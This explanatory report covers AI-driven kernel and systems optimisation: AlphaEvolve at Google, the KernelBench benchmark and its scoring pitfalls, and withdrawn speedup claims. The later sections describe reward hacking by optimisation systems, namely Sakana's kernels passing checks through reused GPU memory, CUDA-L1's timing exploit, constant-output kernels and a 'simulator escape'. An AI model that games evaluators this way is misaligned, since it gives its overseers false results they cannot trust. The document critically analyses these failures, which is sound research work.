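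The researchers automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with. They used half of the shapes to guide the search, in which AlphaEvolve proposed new versions of the rule and the evaluator timed the kernel with each version on real TPUs. They kept the other half to test whether the finished rule also worked for shapes outside the search.

The rule can't change what the kernel computes, so every candidate produced the same matrix product, apart from small rounding differences if the additions happened in a different order. This meant a candidate could not improve its score by skipping part of the work, a common problem when a language model writes the whole kernel.

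The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the existing one, which Google's experts had written. Novikov and colleagues do not specify whether this average covers all the shapes or only the test shapes. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, and Google uses the new rule in production. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues estimate that engineers would usually need several months, though they gave the figure as weeks in the announcement of AlphaEvolve.

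The Gemini kernel still uses the schoolbook method, so the 1% did not come from AlphaEvolve's new multiplication schemes. Some readers thought it did. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, for example, credited it to a better matrix multiplication algorithm than AlphaTensor's. The announcement may have encouraged this mistake by describing the change as a smarter way to divide a large multiplication into smaller problems, which would also fit Strassen's method.

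### The kernel's share of training time

Novikov and colleagues do not report the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but Amdahl's law gives an estimate. The fraction of total training time saved, here 0.01, equals f × (1 − 1/s), where f is the kernel's share and s is its speedup. The value of s depends on whether "23% speedup" means that the kernel became 1.23 times as fast or, as VentureBeat reads it, that it takes 23% less time.

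| Meaning of 23% | Speedup of the kernel | Estimated share of training time | Speedup of the run if the kernel took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% more work in the same time | 1.23× | 5.3% | 1.06× |
| 23% less time for the same work | 1.30× | 4.3% | 1.05× |

Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have shortened the run by only about 4% or 5%, and AlphaEvolve achieved about a fifth of that reduction.

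These shares are inferred from two rounded figures. Any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, so the kernel's share could be between about 2% and 8%. The average speedup could also be misleading if it counts every shape equally. Suppose one shape takes 90% of the kernel's time and becomes 1.10 times as fast, while another takes 10% and becomes 1.36 times as fast. The average speedup is 1.23×, but the kernel's total time falls by only 11%, so the kernel would have to account for about 9% of training time to explain the 1% saving.

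This kernel's share is only about 5%, even though training consists largely of matrix multiplication. It probably performs only some of the matrix products, while other kernels or code generated by the XLA compiler perform the rest.

### Attention on GPUs

Google also used AlphaEvolve on attention, the part of a language model that computes how strongly each word or word fragment should draw on the others. The usual method, FlashAttention, computes attention tile by tile, so it never has to store the large table of intermediate scores in main memory. Google's version consists of a Pallas kernel and JAX code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs.

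XLA translates this program into machine code in several stages, each adding more detail about the chip. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve directly edit the code from the intermediate stages to reduce the running time of one configuration of a heavily used model that runs on GPUs. Engineers rarely edit this code by hand, because it is meant for debugging and the compiler has already optimized it.

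Unlike the tiling rule, these edits could change the results. The evaluator therefore compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

The attention kernel became 32% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report the effect on the whole model. If these figures mean speedups of 1.32× and 1.15×, and the two parts originally took up 20% of the model's running time, for example, the model would take at most 5% less time. The announcement gives the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5%, which suggests it may have varied between tests.

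The result applies to inference, or running a trained model. It does not show that training became faster, because training also needs a backward pass, which uses different kernels to calculate how to adjust the weights. Novikov and colleagues present the result as a possible way to improve compilers and do not report that Google put the code into production.

The strength of the baseline is also uncertain. The researchers compared the new code only with the compiler's output for the same program, not with the FlashAttention kernels that experts write in CUDA for particular NVIDIA chips, so a good hand-written kernel might already be as fast. They don't report the GPU model, matrix sizes or running times, so readers can't compare the results with the chip's peak speed.

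### Scheduling jobs in data centres

Google's largest reported gain outside AI training came from a scheduling rule. A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processor cores are still free, or the other way round. It then can't accept more jobs, so its remaining capacity is stranded.

Borg first finds the machines that have room for a job, then ranks them with a scoring rule. It normally chooses the machine with the highest score, although other goals also affect the choice. AlphaEvolve started from the rule in use and found a very short replacement. If c is the share of a machine's free cores that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal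 and to more when they differ, so they favour machines whose free cores and memory match the proportions of the job.

The table applies the rule to a job that needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory (GB) | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 8 | 128 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 16 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

Machine C gets the highest score and machine B the lowest. Two such jobs would use all of B's cores but strand 96 gigabytes of its memory, whereas on A they would use all the cores and all the memory.

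The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google deployed it across all its data centres. Later measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

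The 0.7% figure is better supported than the 32% for attention, because it comes from actual use and covers the whole system. In a fleet of a million identical machines, it would equal the capacity of 7,000. However, Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they measured the gain or whether some data centres kept the old rule for comparison. The gain also probably has little effect on AI training, because the rule is based only on processor cores and memory, while training speed depends mainly on TPUs and GPUs.

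### A circuit in the TPU

The chip design case is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve received the code, in the hardware description language Verilog, for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Google's engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit. The goal was to reduce its size and power use without changing its results.

AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit. As a simple example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in nine bits, so a circuit that carried a tenth bit would waste wiring. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming chip.

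However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into a circuit layout, found the same improvement independently. The finished chip would therefore probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve, which helped by making the change earlier in the design process. The researchers give no figures for the area or power saved.

Google's later accounts leave out this qualification. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) wrote in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that AlphaEvolve had sped up the design of the next TPUs by finding more efficient circuits. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. The update does not identify the circuit, so Dean may have meant a different one. It also describes AlphaEvolve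 as a regular tool in TPU design, again without figures.

### Ernest Davis's assessment

Soon after AlphaEvolve was announced, the computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed it in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). Davis doubted the value of the new multiplication schemes but wrote that the gains inside Google "do seem impressive". Davis added that Google had published too little information to evaluate them properly, and that judging these areas would take more expertise than Davis had. Davis asked the AlphaEvolve team to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing each result had taken, including the unsuccessful ones.

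Davis also found no sign that AlphaEvolve had worked in any language but Python, but the TPU circuit described above was in Verilog and the attention code was in the compiler's internal formats. The request for more information was better founded, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests on Gemini or Google's data centres, although they have been able to run AlphaEvolve on their own programs since Google released it to all its cloud customers in July 2026.

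Later papers by Google researchers give some of the missing details for newer cases, including how long the searches ran and the exact baselines. They also let readers check two of the figures in the May 2026 update.

### Caches and compilers in the May 2026 update

The update reports that AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory, and its replacement policy determines which data to remove when the cache is full. This is probably the project described in *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which also reports two days and compares that with months of human effort in nearly the same words.

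Gupta and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write C++ policies for a processor simulator, starting from the code of the best existing policy, published in 2022. They scored each policy by the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. On recordings of Google's workloads, the new policy scored 5.3% higher than the 2022 one. On a standard set of test programs that researchers had studied for years, an 18-day search gained 0.9%. Designing a policy for Google's workloads by hand was estimated to take months. Both gains were measured on simulated CPUs, so they do not show that any of Google's existing machines became faster.

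The search also exploited a loophole in the simulator, which Gupta and colleagues call a "simulator escape". They explain that researchers designed simulators for people acting in good faith. The language models also sometimes ignored hardware limits, so the researchers checked by hand that the final policies could work in a real chip.

The update reports that compiler improvements cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. This figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to improve LLVM. Its main test was on inlining, in which a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. These copies usually make a program larger, but if a program calls a function only once, inlining it removes both the call and the separate function. The compiler therefore needs a rule for deciding which calls to inline.

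AlphaEvolve wrote the inlining rule in C++ and left some numbers for an autotuner to fill in. For each candidate, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, compiled an internal Google search application and measured the size of the compiled program. LLVM checks that each inlining step is allowed, so a bad rule can make a program large or slow but not incorrect. The best rule had 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's hand-written rule, but it is meant only to reduce program size, while the hand-written rule has a wider purpose.

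The new rule reduced the size of more than ten Google programs by an average of 8.79%. Google's existing neural network for the same task achieved 8.52%, so the new rule makes programs only about 0.3% smaller than the network does. The network was about two years old, and the researchers had not retrained it. The new rule's main advantage is that engineers can read and maintain it like any other code.

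Making programs faster proved harder. In the October 2025 talk *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues reported an inlining rule that made programs run 0.2% slower than LLVM's rule did. For the later paper, they first ran a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stopped improving when its rule was still 2.4% slower. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM when it started from nothing. It succeeded only when it started from the older model's best rule, producing one that was 0.61% faster. The test program was LLVM's own C++ compiler.

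Two smaller experiments are closer to AI training because they concern the XLA compiler. In one, AlphaEvolve improved the choice between equivalent forms of a computation by 7%, though this figure came from a formula's estimate rather than from timing the programs. In the other, it searched for good ways to divide a model among many TPUs, and the result was comparable to the best entries in a programming contest. Neither method had yet been tested in complete runs.

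The update includes other figures without describing the tests behind them. One is that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data a system writes to storage divided by the amount its users asked it to save, so a ratio of 10 would fall to 8. The update also has no figures for how much faster or cheaper the database became.

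### Customers' training speed

The largest speedups in the update come from companies outside Google. The payment company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The software company Schrödinger made training and inference about four times as fast for models that predict the forces between atoms. These gains far exceed the 1% for Gemini, but the starting points were very different.

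Schrödinger's slowest step was the Ewald summation, which adds up the long-range forces between atoms. *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) explains that the old PyTorch code used simple loops, which handle one item at a time. AlphaEvolve replaced them with matrix multiplications that process many items at once. GPUs are built for this kind of work, so the old code probably left much of the chip idle. A programmer could have got part of the speedup by making the same change by hand, although Sanu and Nawalgaria note that no standard method for it existed.

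It is also unclear whether the fourfold gain applies to a whole training run. The speed score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30, a factor of about 3.8. If the score covers only the Ewald summation, then by Amdahl's law the whole run could speed up by a similar factor only if that step took up nearly all of the time. Schrödinger still plans to test whether AlphaEvolve can beat GPU kernels written by experts.

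Klarna's result came from a three-week search that tried nearly 6,000 programs, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Klarna needed exactly reproducible training because it works in a regulated industry. Its engineers describe the changes as "deep architectural rewrites" and report that model quality also improved, which suggests that AlphaEvolve changed the model or its training method as well as the speed of the code. If so, the doubling is a comparison of two different ways of training, whereas the new Gemini rule left the computation unchanged.

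InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that all the performance figures in the release announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. The 1% saving for Gemini does cover the whole training process, and the baseline was a rule written by experts. The Klarna and Schrödinger figures don't show how much AlphaEvolve would improve a training program that specialists had already tuned.

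## KernelBench: testing whether language models can write GPU kernels

KernelBench is a public benchmark that tests how well language models write GPU kernels. In each task, a model is given a short PyTorch program and has to write a faster one that returns the same results. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton released the benchmark in December 2024, and *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first results. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run it, whereas outsiders can't repeat Google's tests on Gemini.

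### Tasks and scoring

The benchmark has 250 tasks in three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product or a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, such as a convolution followed by adding a constant and replacing negative numbers with zero.
- Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as the image-recognition network AlexNet.

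Each task fixes the size and number format of the inputs, with 32-bit as the standard format. The model can use any programming language and replace some or all of the operations. The test runs the old and new programs on five random inputs, accepts differences of up to about 0.01 in their outputs, and times both repeatedly.

The main score, fast_p, is the fraction of all tasks in which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p. Here are five invented results.

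| Task | Correct | Old time (ms) | New time (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 | 2 | 3.0× |
| B | yes | 4 | 10 | 0.4× |
| C | yes | 6 | 5 | 1.2× |
| D | no | 5 | 1 | 5.0× |
| E | yes | 9 | 10 | 0.9× |

Task D's kernel gives wrong results, so it counts toward none of the scores. The other four kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 80%. Of these, only A and C are faster than the baseline, so fast_1 is 40%. Only A is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%.

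### The first results

Ouyang and colleagues used two baselines: plain PyTorch (eager mode) and PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, which first looks for operations to fuse. The table gives fast_1 for Levels 1, 2 and 3 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Against plain PyTorch | Against the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4%, 5%, 0% | 18%, 4%, 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10%, 7%, 2% | 29%, 2%, 2% |
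| OpenAI o1 | 10%, 24%, 12% | 28%, 19%, 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12%, 36%, 2% | 38%, 37%, 2% |

On Level 1, the models' kernels beat the compiler more often than they beat plain PyTorch. Compiled programs have a small fixed overhead on every run, which can outweigh the gain from compiling when the task is tiny.

Many kernels failed to run or gave wrong results, and Ouyang and colleagues found none that used Tensor Cores successfully. Feedback helped a great deal. DeepSeek R1's scores against plain PyTorch rose to 43%, 72% and 18% when it was given error messages and timings over ten rounds. More attempts without feedback helped less on the hardest tasks. For example, DeepSeek V3 made 100 attempts at each of 34 convolution tasks and never produced a correct kernel.

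### METR's test of stronger agents

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, argued in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that such tests had drawn out only a small part of the models' ability. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks. Some had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. Others had outputs that barely depended on the input, so a program could pass by returning a stored result. It then added 14 tasks based on newer systems, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

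The agent KernelAgent makes eight attempts at a task in parallel. Whenever one finishes, the agent picks an earlier result, taking speed into account, and a language model starts a new attempt from it. Most models had 300 attempts per task, and the more expensive o1 had 40. The models also received documentation for Triton and CUDA.

METR reported the geometric mean speedup, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups, so 2× and 0.5× cancel out. If every attempt at a task was slower than the original code, METR counted the task as 1×. On an H100 GPU, the best kernels from the original KernelBench agents averaged 1.05× over plain PyTorch. With KernelAgent, the same three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) reached 1.81×, as did the newer o3-mini alone. The best kernels from all the models together reached 2.01×.

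The agents spent up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original tests, and were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts. METR estimated that optimizing a program with o3-mini pays for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. Human engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so small projects rarely hire them for this work.

The jump from 1.05× to 1.81× with the same models strongly supports METR's argument about weak testing. METR stressed that it doesn't show the models could replace kernel engineers. The baseline was simple PyTorch code, and the tasks covered only inference on a single GPU. METR estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model design. Its agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints.

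### The Stanford kernels of May 2025

In May 2025, members of the KernelBench team published several kernels that matched or beat PyTorch's own. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* reports their speedups on an L40S GPU.

| Operation | Number format | Speedup over plain PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 32-bit | 4.84× |
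| Convolution with two further steps | 32-bit | 2.90× |
| Convolution | 32-bit | 1.80× |
| Softmax | 32-bit | 1.12× |
| Matrix product, 4,096 rows | 32-bit | 1.01× |
| Matrix product | 16-bit | 0.52× |
| Attention | 16-bit | 0.09× |

The team found these kernels while trying to produce training data. The models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas in words and wrote several versions of each, rather than repeatedly revising one kernel. The fastest versions became the starting points for the next round. The whole search used only about 7 million tokens (word fragments). It covered ten tasks, and the published kernels are highlights, so they don't show a typical result.

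The first convolution kernel took 7.02 milliseconds, compared with PyTorch's 1.41, and the thirteenth round brought it down to 0.795. In round 2, the model made one of the largest improvements, halving the running time by turning the convolution into a 16-bit matrix product for the Tensor Cores. The inputs were 32-bit, so some of the speedup came from calculating less precisely, which KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 allows. *The FM Agent* (2025) uses a tolerance of 0.0001 for its own KernelBench tests, which leaves less room to gain speed this way.

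### Why 32-bit baselines are easier to beat

Chip makers put the most work into kernels for the low-precision formats common in AI training. The Stanford team suggests that 32-bit kernels are easier to beat because they are less common and often less optimized on recent chips. The team's 16-bit matrix multiplication kernel was about half as fast as PyTorch's.

A baseline can also be weak because the task is unusual. The layer-normalization task rescales 16 blocks of about 4 million numbers each, while a language model typically normalizes many rows of a few thousand numbers each. A kernel designed for short rows may assign each block to a single processor, leaving most of the chip idle.

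A program can also beat the KernelBench baseline by changing a PyTorch setting, without containing a better kernel. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply 32-bit matrices on Tensor Cores by first rounding the entries to TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits. This can make a large matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast. One line of code turns on this rounding, but the baseline leaves it off.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned on TF32 in the baseline and retested seven models on an H200 GPU. Each model had five attempts per task and no feedback. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. Stricter correctness tests account for some of the drop, but on Level 2 the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×.

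The lower figure may understate what GPT-5.5 can do. The method keeps kernels that models wrote for the old test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new baseline puts those that use NVIDIA's library for matrix products at a disadvantage. Such a kernel can be slower than the baseline simply because it leaves TF32 off. In one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5 used the library for the product and fused the four steps after it, yet the program ran at 0.21× the baseline's speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fusion saving little when the product takes most of the time. That would explain a small gain, but running the product without Tensor Cores would better explain why the program was almost five times slower than the baseline.

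The 16-bit format bf16 gives a fairer comparison because both programs use Tensor Cores by default. With bf16, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90× on Level 1, 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3. The Level 2 gains came mainly from fusing the steps around a matrix product. Tensor Cores finish a bf16 product about twice as fast as a TF32 one, so memory traffic between steps takes a larger share of the time and fusion saves more. The program that ran at 0.21× with 32-bit numbers reached 1.70× in bf16.

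### Scores in 2026

Newer systems write correct kernels for nearly every task. *EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) guides GPT-5.1 through the stages an expert might follow, starting with the algorithm and then moving to the division of work among threads, the tile sizes and the memory accesses. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning on 6,000 synthetic tasks, with up to 200 turns to write, test and revise each program. The model receives fixed rewards for beating plain PyTorch and the compiler by more than 5%, because rewarding the speedup itself would have favoured easy tasks.

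The next table combines the three levels. The percentages are fast_1 scores, and the last two columns give average speedups.

| System | GPU | Beats plain PyTorch | Beats compiler | Over plain PyTorch | Over compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, one attempt | L40S | 20% | 30% | | |
| DeepSeek R1, ten rounds | L40S | 50% | | | |
| EGG with GPT-5.1 | RTX 4090 | 88% | | 2.13× | 1.60× |
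| Gemini 3 Pro | NVIDIA | 88% | 70% | 1.92× | 1.42× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | NVIDIA | 90% | 66% | 1.99× | 1.46× |
| CUDA Agent | NVIDIA | 98% | 97% | 2.60× | 2.11× |
| GPT-5.5, original baseline | H200 | | | 1.43× | |
| GPT-5.5, TF32 baseline and stricter tests | H200 | 53% | | 0.88× | |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different chips and numbers of attempts. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.1 but was tested without feedback. Progress since early 2025 is still clear. According to *CudaForge* (2025), Kevin-32B, a model trained specifically to write kernels, averaged a speedup of only 1.10× on Levels 1 and 2, even with 16 parallel searches of eight rounds each.

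The compiler accounts for part of the gains over plain PyTorch. In Han and colleagues' tests, it beat plain PyTorch on 72% of Level 1 tasks, 84% of Level 2 tasks and 92% of Level 3 tasks, or about 81% overall. Using it requires one added line of code and no language model. On whole networks (Level 3), the compiler's most thorough setting averaged a 1.48× speedup, nearly as much as EGG's 1.52×. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 1.10× over the compiler on those tasks.

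### What an average speedup over PyTorch can show

A high average shows that a model can turn simple code into correct, faster code for particular input sizes, which is useful to a researcher who would otherwise run plain PyTorch. It is weak evidence of how much faster a large training run would become, because KernelBench counts every task equally, while training spends most of its time on matrix products. If a model makes nine small operations three times as fast and leaves a matrix product unchanged, the geometric mean speedup is 2.69×. If that matrix product takes 80% of the running time, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.15× for the whole program.

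The original tasks also had very small inputs. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds regardless of how much work it does. Suppose starting a kernel takes 5 microseconds, and a task has three operations that each need 1 microsecond of work. Three separate kernels take 18 microseconds and one fused kernel takes 8, a speedup of 2.25×. If each operation needs 2 milliseconds of work, saving the same 10 microseconds gives a speedup of less than 1.01×.

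Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of Level 1 and 2 tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100. It introduced a revised version later in 2025, with larger inputs so that most of these tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. For example, the task that replaces negative numbers with zero went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Results can differ considerably between versions. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* reports an average speedup of 1.87× on the original tasks but 1.24× on the revised ones.

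Some tasks contain work that never affects the result. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The PyTorch code performs a full matrix product, but a kernel written by a model only scales each row and runs 13 times as fast. Three Level 2 tasks always return zero. One replaces all positive numbers, then all negative numbers, with zero. A program that skips the calculation and returns zeros is correct for every input, and Zhang and colleagues found that it can score a speedup of 30× to 200×. They excluded these three tasks.

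A few such results can distort an average. If 97 tasks run at 1× and three at 100×, the geometric mean is 1.15× but the ordinary mean is 3.97×. Han and colleagues appear to use the ordinary mean, because their overall 2.13× equals the ordinary mean of the three levels, weighted by the number of tasks.

Researchers also differ in how they score failures and slow kernels. For the five invented results above, the correct kernels have an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.38× and a geometric mean of 1.07×. METR's rule, which counts a failure or a slower kernel as 1×, gives 1.29×. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counts a failure as 0.1× and caps speedups at 10×, which gives 0.66×.

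### Scoring against the hardware limit

NVIDIA's newer benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, avoids some of these problems by also comparing each kernel with the fastest time theoretically possible on the chip. Its 235 tasks come from 124 real models and include low-precision formats and the backward pass used in training. The score is (b − h) / ((k − h) + (b − h)), where b is the baseline's time, h the hardware limit and k the new kernel's time. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 2 and the new kernel takes 4, the score is 8 / (2 + 8) = 0.8.

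*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the leading results as of November 2026 on three of the benchmark's four public rankings. Its system runs many copies of Claude Opus 5.5, which build on a shared archive of earlier kernels. On NVIDIA's B200 GPU, the system's average score was 0.82 for single operations, 0.82 for fused operations and 0.91 for low-precision tasks. Across these 209 tasks, its kernels averaged a 4.40× speedup over the benchmark's baseline, an optimized PyTorch version, though two were slower.

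On Qu and colleagues' own machines, almost the same kernels averaged an 11.2× speedup over PyTorch's compiler. A higher clock speed accounts for a factor of about 1.2 in the difference, and the other factor of 2.1 arises because the compiled code ran slower than the official baseline. Even the compiler can therefore be a weak baseline on a new chip.

The largest average gain, 9.19×, was on the low-precision tasks, where the Stanford kernels of 2025 had done worst. NVIDIA has already heavily tuned the standard 16-bit matrix product, but most of the fused or low-precision operations in the benchmark have no library kernel that uses the B200's newest features. By the benchmark's estimate, a perfect kernel would be about 38 times as fast as the baseline on the low-precision tasks, compared with about 10 times on the single and fused operations.

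## Large speedup claims that failed: Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1

In 2025, two teams reported speedups of 100× and more on KernelBench tasks, and both later withdrew most of the claimed gains. Their systems searched for the kernels with the best measured times, but many of the highest-scoring programs exploited faults in the evaluators and were not actually faster. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score this way without doing the intended task.

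### Sakana's announcement

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that turns PyTorch code into CUDA kernels. As *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports, the company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages:

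1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes the network's weights as inputs.
2. A model translates the function into CUDA. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong results, a model summarizes the error and the system tries again.
3. An evolutionary search makes the kernel faster. In each round, the models see up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose four new ones, which the system tests and times.
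4. An archive of finished kernels provides examples for related tasks.

The search used the models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Sakana tested the system on all 250 KernelBench tasks, using an H100 GPU. The largest speedups Lange and colleagues reported were 381× for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of an image separately, and 147× for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

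Such results were exceptional even by Sakana's own figures, which put the median speedup at 1.34× over all tasks and 1.52× over the 186 tasks in which the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The kernels covered only inference, but Sakana wrote that the technology could also speed up training (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

### How the evaluator accepted wrong results

Sakana had released its kernels, including more than 17,000 that it described as verified, so outside users could check them. Within a day, they found that a kernel credited with a speedup of about 150×, probably the one for lower triangular matrices, was about three times slower than PyTorch.

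Sakana said its system had found a "memory exploit" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit of this kind. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch code, which writes the correct answer to the GPU's memory. The program later frees that memory without erasing it. If the new kernel then requests space for a result of the same size, it may receive the same block. A kernel that writes nothing will then return PyTorch's answer and pass the test.

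Suppose the correct result is 7, 2, 9, 4, and a faulty kernel computes only the first number. If it runs after PyTorch, its output memory may already contain the other three numbers, left over from PyTorch's result, so the kernel's result looks correct. If the kernel runs first, those three positions contain whatever was there before, and the test fails.

Sakana had already found a similar problem before the announcement and had thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. By 24 February, the company had acknowledged the memory exploit and others in the benchmark's tasks in a statement, apologized to readers for its oversight, and promised a revised paper. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI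 CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would be a speedup of 1.1× to 2×.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) tested the kernels Sakana released and repeated the search with the fault removed. The reported figures in the table match those Sakana gave for Level 1, with plain PyTorch as the baseline.

| | Reported by Sakana | Released kernels, tested again | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup, all tasks | 1.13× | 0.82× | 1.10× |
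| Tasks with a speedup | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52× | 1.66× | 2.94× |

About two-thirds of the reported successes disappeared in the new test. Some may have disappeared for other reasons, because speedups also depend on the GPU and the PyTorch version. The new search recovered most of the successes, so the method itself worked. The typical gain on these tasks was about 10%.

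### Sakana's later paper

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues presented a revised system with newer models and a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran the system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's Levels 1 and 2, where its average speedup was 3.13×. After they excluded flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49×.

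They excluded nearly 90 tasks, most of them only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the PyTorch code inefficient or partly redundant. This filter is broad because a kernel that avoids unnecessary work can be correct and genuinely faster. However, such a speedup mainly reflects poor PyTorch code, and the filter also removed some extreme cases.

In one of these, the task averages a convolution's output across all channels, leaving one number at each position, and then applies softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a single number always becomes 1. The remaining steps turn this into 0.76 times a fixed constant, whatever the input. A kernel that simply returned this value scored a speedup of 124×. Its code still contained the convolution, but nothing used the result, so the compiler could remove it.

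Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input sizes and initial weights, and includes the backward pass used in training. On twelve of its tasks, the system's best kernel for the forward pass was 2.5 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Gains for the backward pass were smaller. Lange and colleagues suggest this is because backward kernels are more complex and models have seen few examples of them.

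The researchers optimized each kernel for one input size and then timed it on others. Kernels for layer normalization and a small network layer lost speed on the new sizes, while those for a block of the image network ResNet kept their advantage. A kernel tuned for one size can be useful if a program always uses that size, but it can't replace a general library routine.

### CUDA-L1's average falls from 17.7× to 3.12×

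In July 2025 the company DeepReinforce released CUDA-L1, a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 trained to write faster GPU code. Li, Sun and colleagues (*CUDA-L1*, 2025) first trained the model on 2,105 working programs written by six language models, including DeepSeek-V3 itself, then on its own successful programs. The final stage used reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained earlier programs and their speedups, which the model had to compare before writing a new program. Its reward depended on the new program's measured speedup.

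The first version of DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025) reported an average speedup of 17.7× over all 250 KernelBench tasks on an A100 GPU, with a maximum of 449×. The current version reports an average of 3.12× and a maximum of 120×. The paper attributes a false average of 18× to a timing fault that 82 of the 250 programs exploited, and calls those speedups "entirely fake".

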